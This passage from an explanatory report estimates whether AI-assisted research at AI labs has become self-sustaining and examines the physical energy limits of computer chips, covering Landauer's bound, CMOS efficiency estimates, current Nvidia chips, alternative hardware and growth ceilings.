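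Cunningham and colleagues could not measure *x* directly, so they made a rough estimate from reports by engineers at Anthropic. The company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them about four times as productive, and the estimate assumes that AI gave them no gain in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16), well below 15%. They think the true figure is lower because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the real gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point.

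The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. At that rate, with the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

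They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI systems contributed much more to research at the end of that period than at the start. Both the estimate and the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is only weakly supported.

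Including chips in the calculation would strengthen the loop, since better hardware provides more computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. It would also slow the loop, because a new manufacturing process takes years, while developers can put a new algorithm to use within weeks. Software progress could therefore accelerate for some time before it had much effect on chips, and it might stall before then for lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

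### The least energy an operation can use

However much research AI can do, chips cannot improve past the limits of physics. The limit that researchers have studied most closely is the energy each operation needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer at IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere, so it leaves as heat. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

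Silicon chips cannot get close to that figure, because random heat would flip a transistor about half the time if its energy barrier were that low. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and they allow for a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors.)

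One arithmetic operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 or so transistors, and about a tenth of them switch during each multiplication. The minimum is therefore about 30 switches, and control circuits could raise the number to 3,000.

Wires add a second cost, because each switch has to charge the wire that carries its signal. The energy is

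capacitance per metre × length of wire × number of wires × voltage².

Ho and colleagues assume that engineers might eventually reduce the capacitance tenfold, shorten the average wire from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and lower the voltage from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring would each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

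Because the ranges are so wide, the estimate of the limit comes from a simulation with many combinations of values. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, each operation would use more than 70,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, known as Landauer's bound.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit for 16-bit arithmetic at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Chips could therefore become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of five, so gains within one standard deviation range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. At the 40% annual improvement that Rahman measured for leading chips, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's release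 in 2022.

### How much of the room chips have used since

Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, achieved less than one of the nearly eight doublings in the 207-fold gain. By Dally's figures, it is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 on 8-bit numbers. But it draws 1,000 to 1,200 watts, depending on the version, while the H100 draws 700. It is therefore only about 1.5 to 1.75 times as efficient, which leaves a further gain of roughly 120- to 140-fold.

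On actual 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the B200 performs about 10,000 trillion operations a second, or 8 to 10 trillion per joule, which is around 500 times below the limit. This figure differs from the earlier one because Ho and colleagues' assumption implies a fourfold gain from halving the number of bits, whereas the B200 gains only a factor of two.

Nvidia's experimental low-voltage chip is within a factor of 50 of the limit. It runs too slowly to be a good guide to commercial chips, but it shows that part of the remaining gain is possible without new physics.

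The limit may be too generous. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, and real chips use far more energy to fetch data. In their table of present-day energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Chips avoid much of this energy use, but not all of it, by using each number many times after fetching it.

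### Candidates beyond today's chips

Of the proposed successors, stacking transistors in layers is the closest to current practice. Manufacturers already build flash memory this way, and Huawei plans a layered phone chip. Stacking brings memory nearer to the processor, which reduces the largest use of energy in present chips. But even if engineers can get the heat out, stacking does little to change the ultimate limit. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, wires account for half of the energy, so eliminating their energy use would only double efficiency.

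Light is useful for carrying data. Sending a bit off a chip through a wire takes 1 to 10 picojoules, and the energy needed rises with distance, while an optical link uses most of its energy at the two ends. Data centres already connect their machines with optical fibre. The case for computing with light is much weaker, because optical components have to be hundreds of nanometres wide and chips would still need electronic memory. Optical links could therefore help chips get closer to the silicon limit without replacing silicon.

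Superconducting circuits, which IBM tried in its Josephson programme, switch fast and waste little energy, but cooling them takes a lot. An ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, and real ones need several times more. Landauer's bound is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but the work an ideal refrigerator needs cancels that advantage exactly. Superconducting computers could still beat silicon, because silicon operates far above the bound. They would have to save more energy than the cooling uses, and designers would have to solve the problem of dense memory that helped end IBM's programme.

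Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could, in principle, go below Landauer's bound, which applies to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and it recovers the energy stored in its wires instead of turning it into heat. It has to charge those wires gradually, and the energy lost is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. A circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed might lose a tenth of the energy per operation, but the owner would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. That could become worthwhile if chips became very cheap and electricity stayed expensive. Ho and colleagues describe such methods as very challenging to implement in digital silicon and leave them out of their estimate.

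None of the four has matched the transistor's decades of repeatable gains in cost, speed and energy. Stacking and optical links have the best evidence, but they work within the silicon limit. The other two could go beyond it but do not yet compete with silicon in ordinary computing.

### What a ceiling does to growth

An energy limit also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips were free but used as much power, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If chips were free and also 207 times as efficient, the electricity would cost about $15, and computing would be about 2,200 times cheaper than on an H100. Research on silicon chips could not lower the cost further unless electricity prices fell or users accepted less precise numbers.

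At the 49% annual gain that Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, a 2,200-fold improvement would take 19 years. Varying the energy estimate by one standard deviation gives a range of 15 to 23 years. Because the growth is exponential, a fivefold error in the limit moves the date by only four years. If AI researchers doubled the pace, chips would reach the limit in about half the time.

The 100,000-fold ceiling in *GATE* is higher because Epoch AI assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper and compares 16-bit operations today with 4-bit operations at the limit. Correcting for the difference in precision lowers the possible gain to around 6,000-fold.

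Even the generous ceiling has a large effect in the model. It reduces the improvement in chips over twenty years of constant research spending from 98-fold to 47-fold, and with ten times the spending, from about 400-fold to 119-fold. Much of this slowdown comes from the shape of the equation, in which growth falls as soon as chips start to approach the limit. Physics does not require this, and engineers could instead keep up their pace until they were close to the limit and then slow down abruptly. Data from the early part of the curve would not show which path they were on.

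Once efficiency stops improving, more computing requires proportionally more electricity. *GATE* also limits total computing to what chips at maximum efficiency could do with energy equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is roughly 80 times all the energy people use today. That energy would support about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, hundreds of millions of times what Nvidia's 2026 output of AI chips can perform. If annual output kept growing 2.5-fold, a single year's chips would reach that limit in about two decades.
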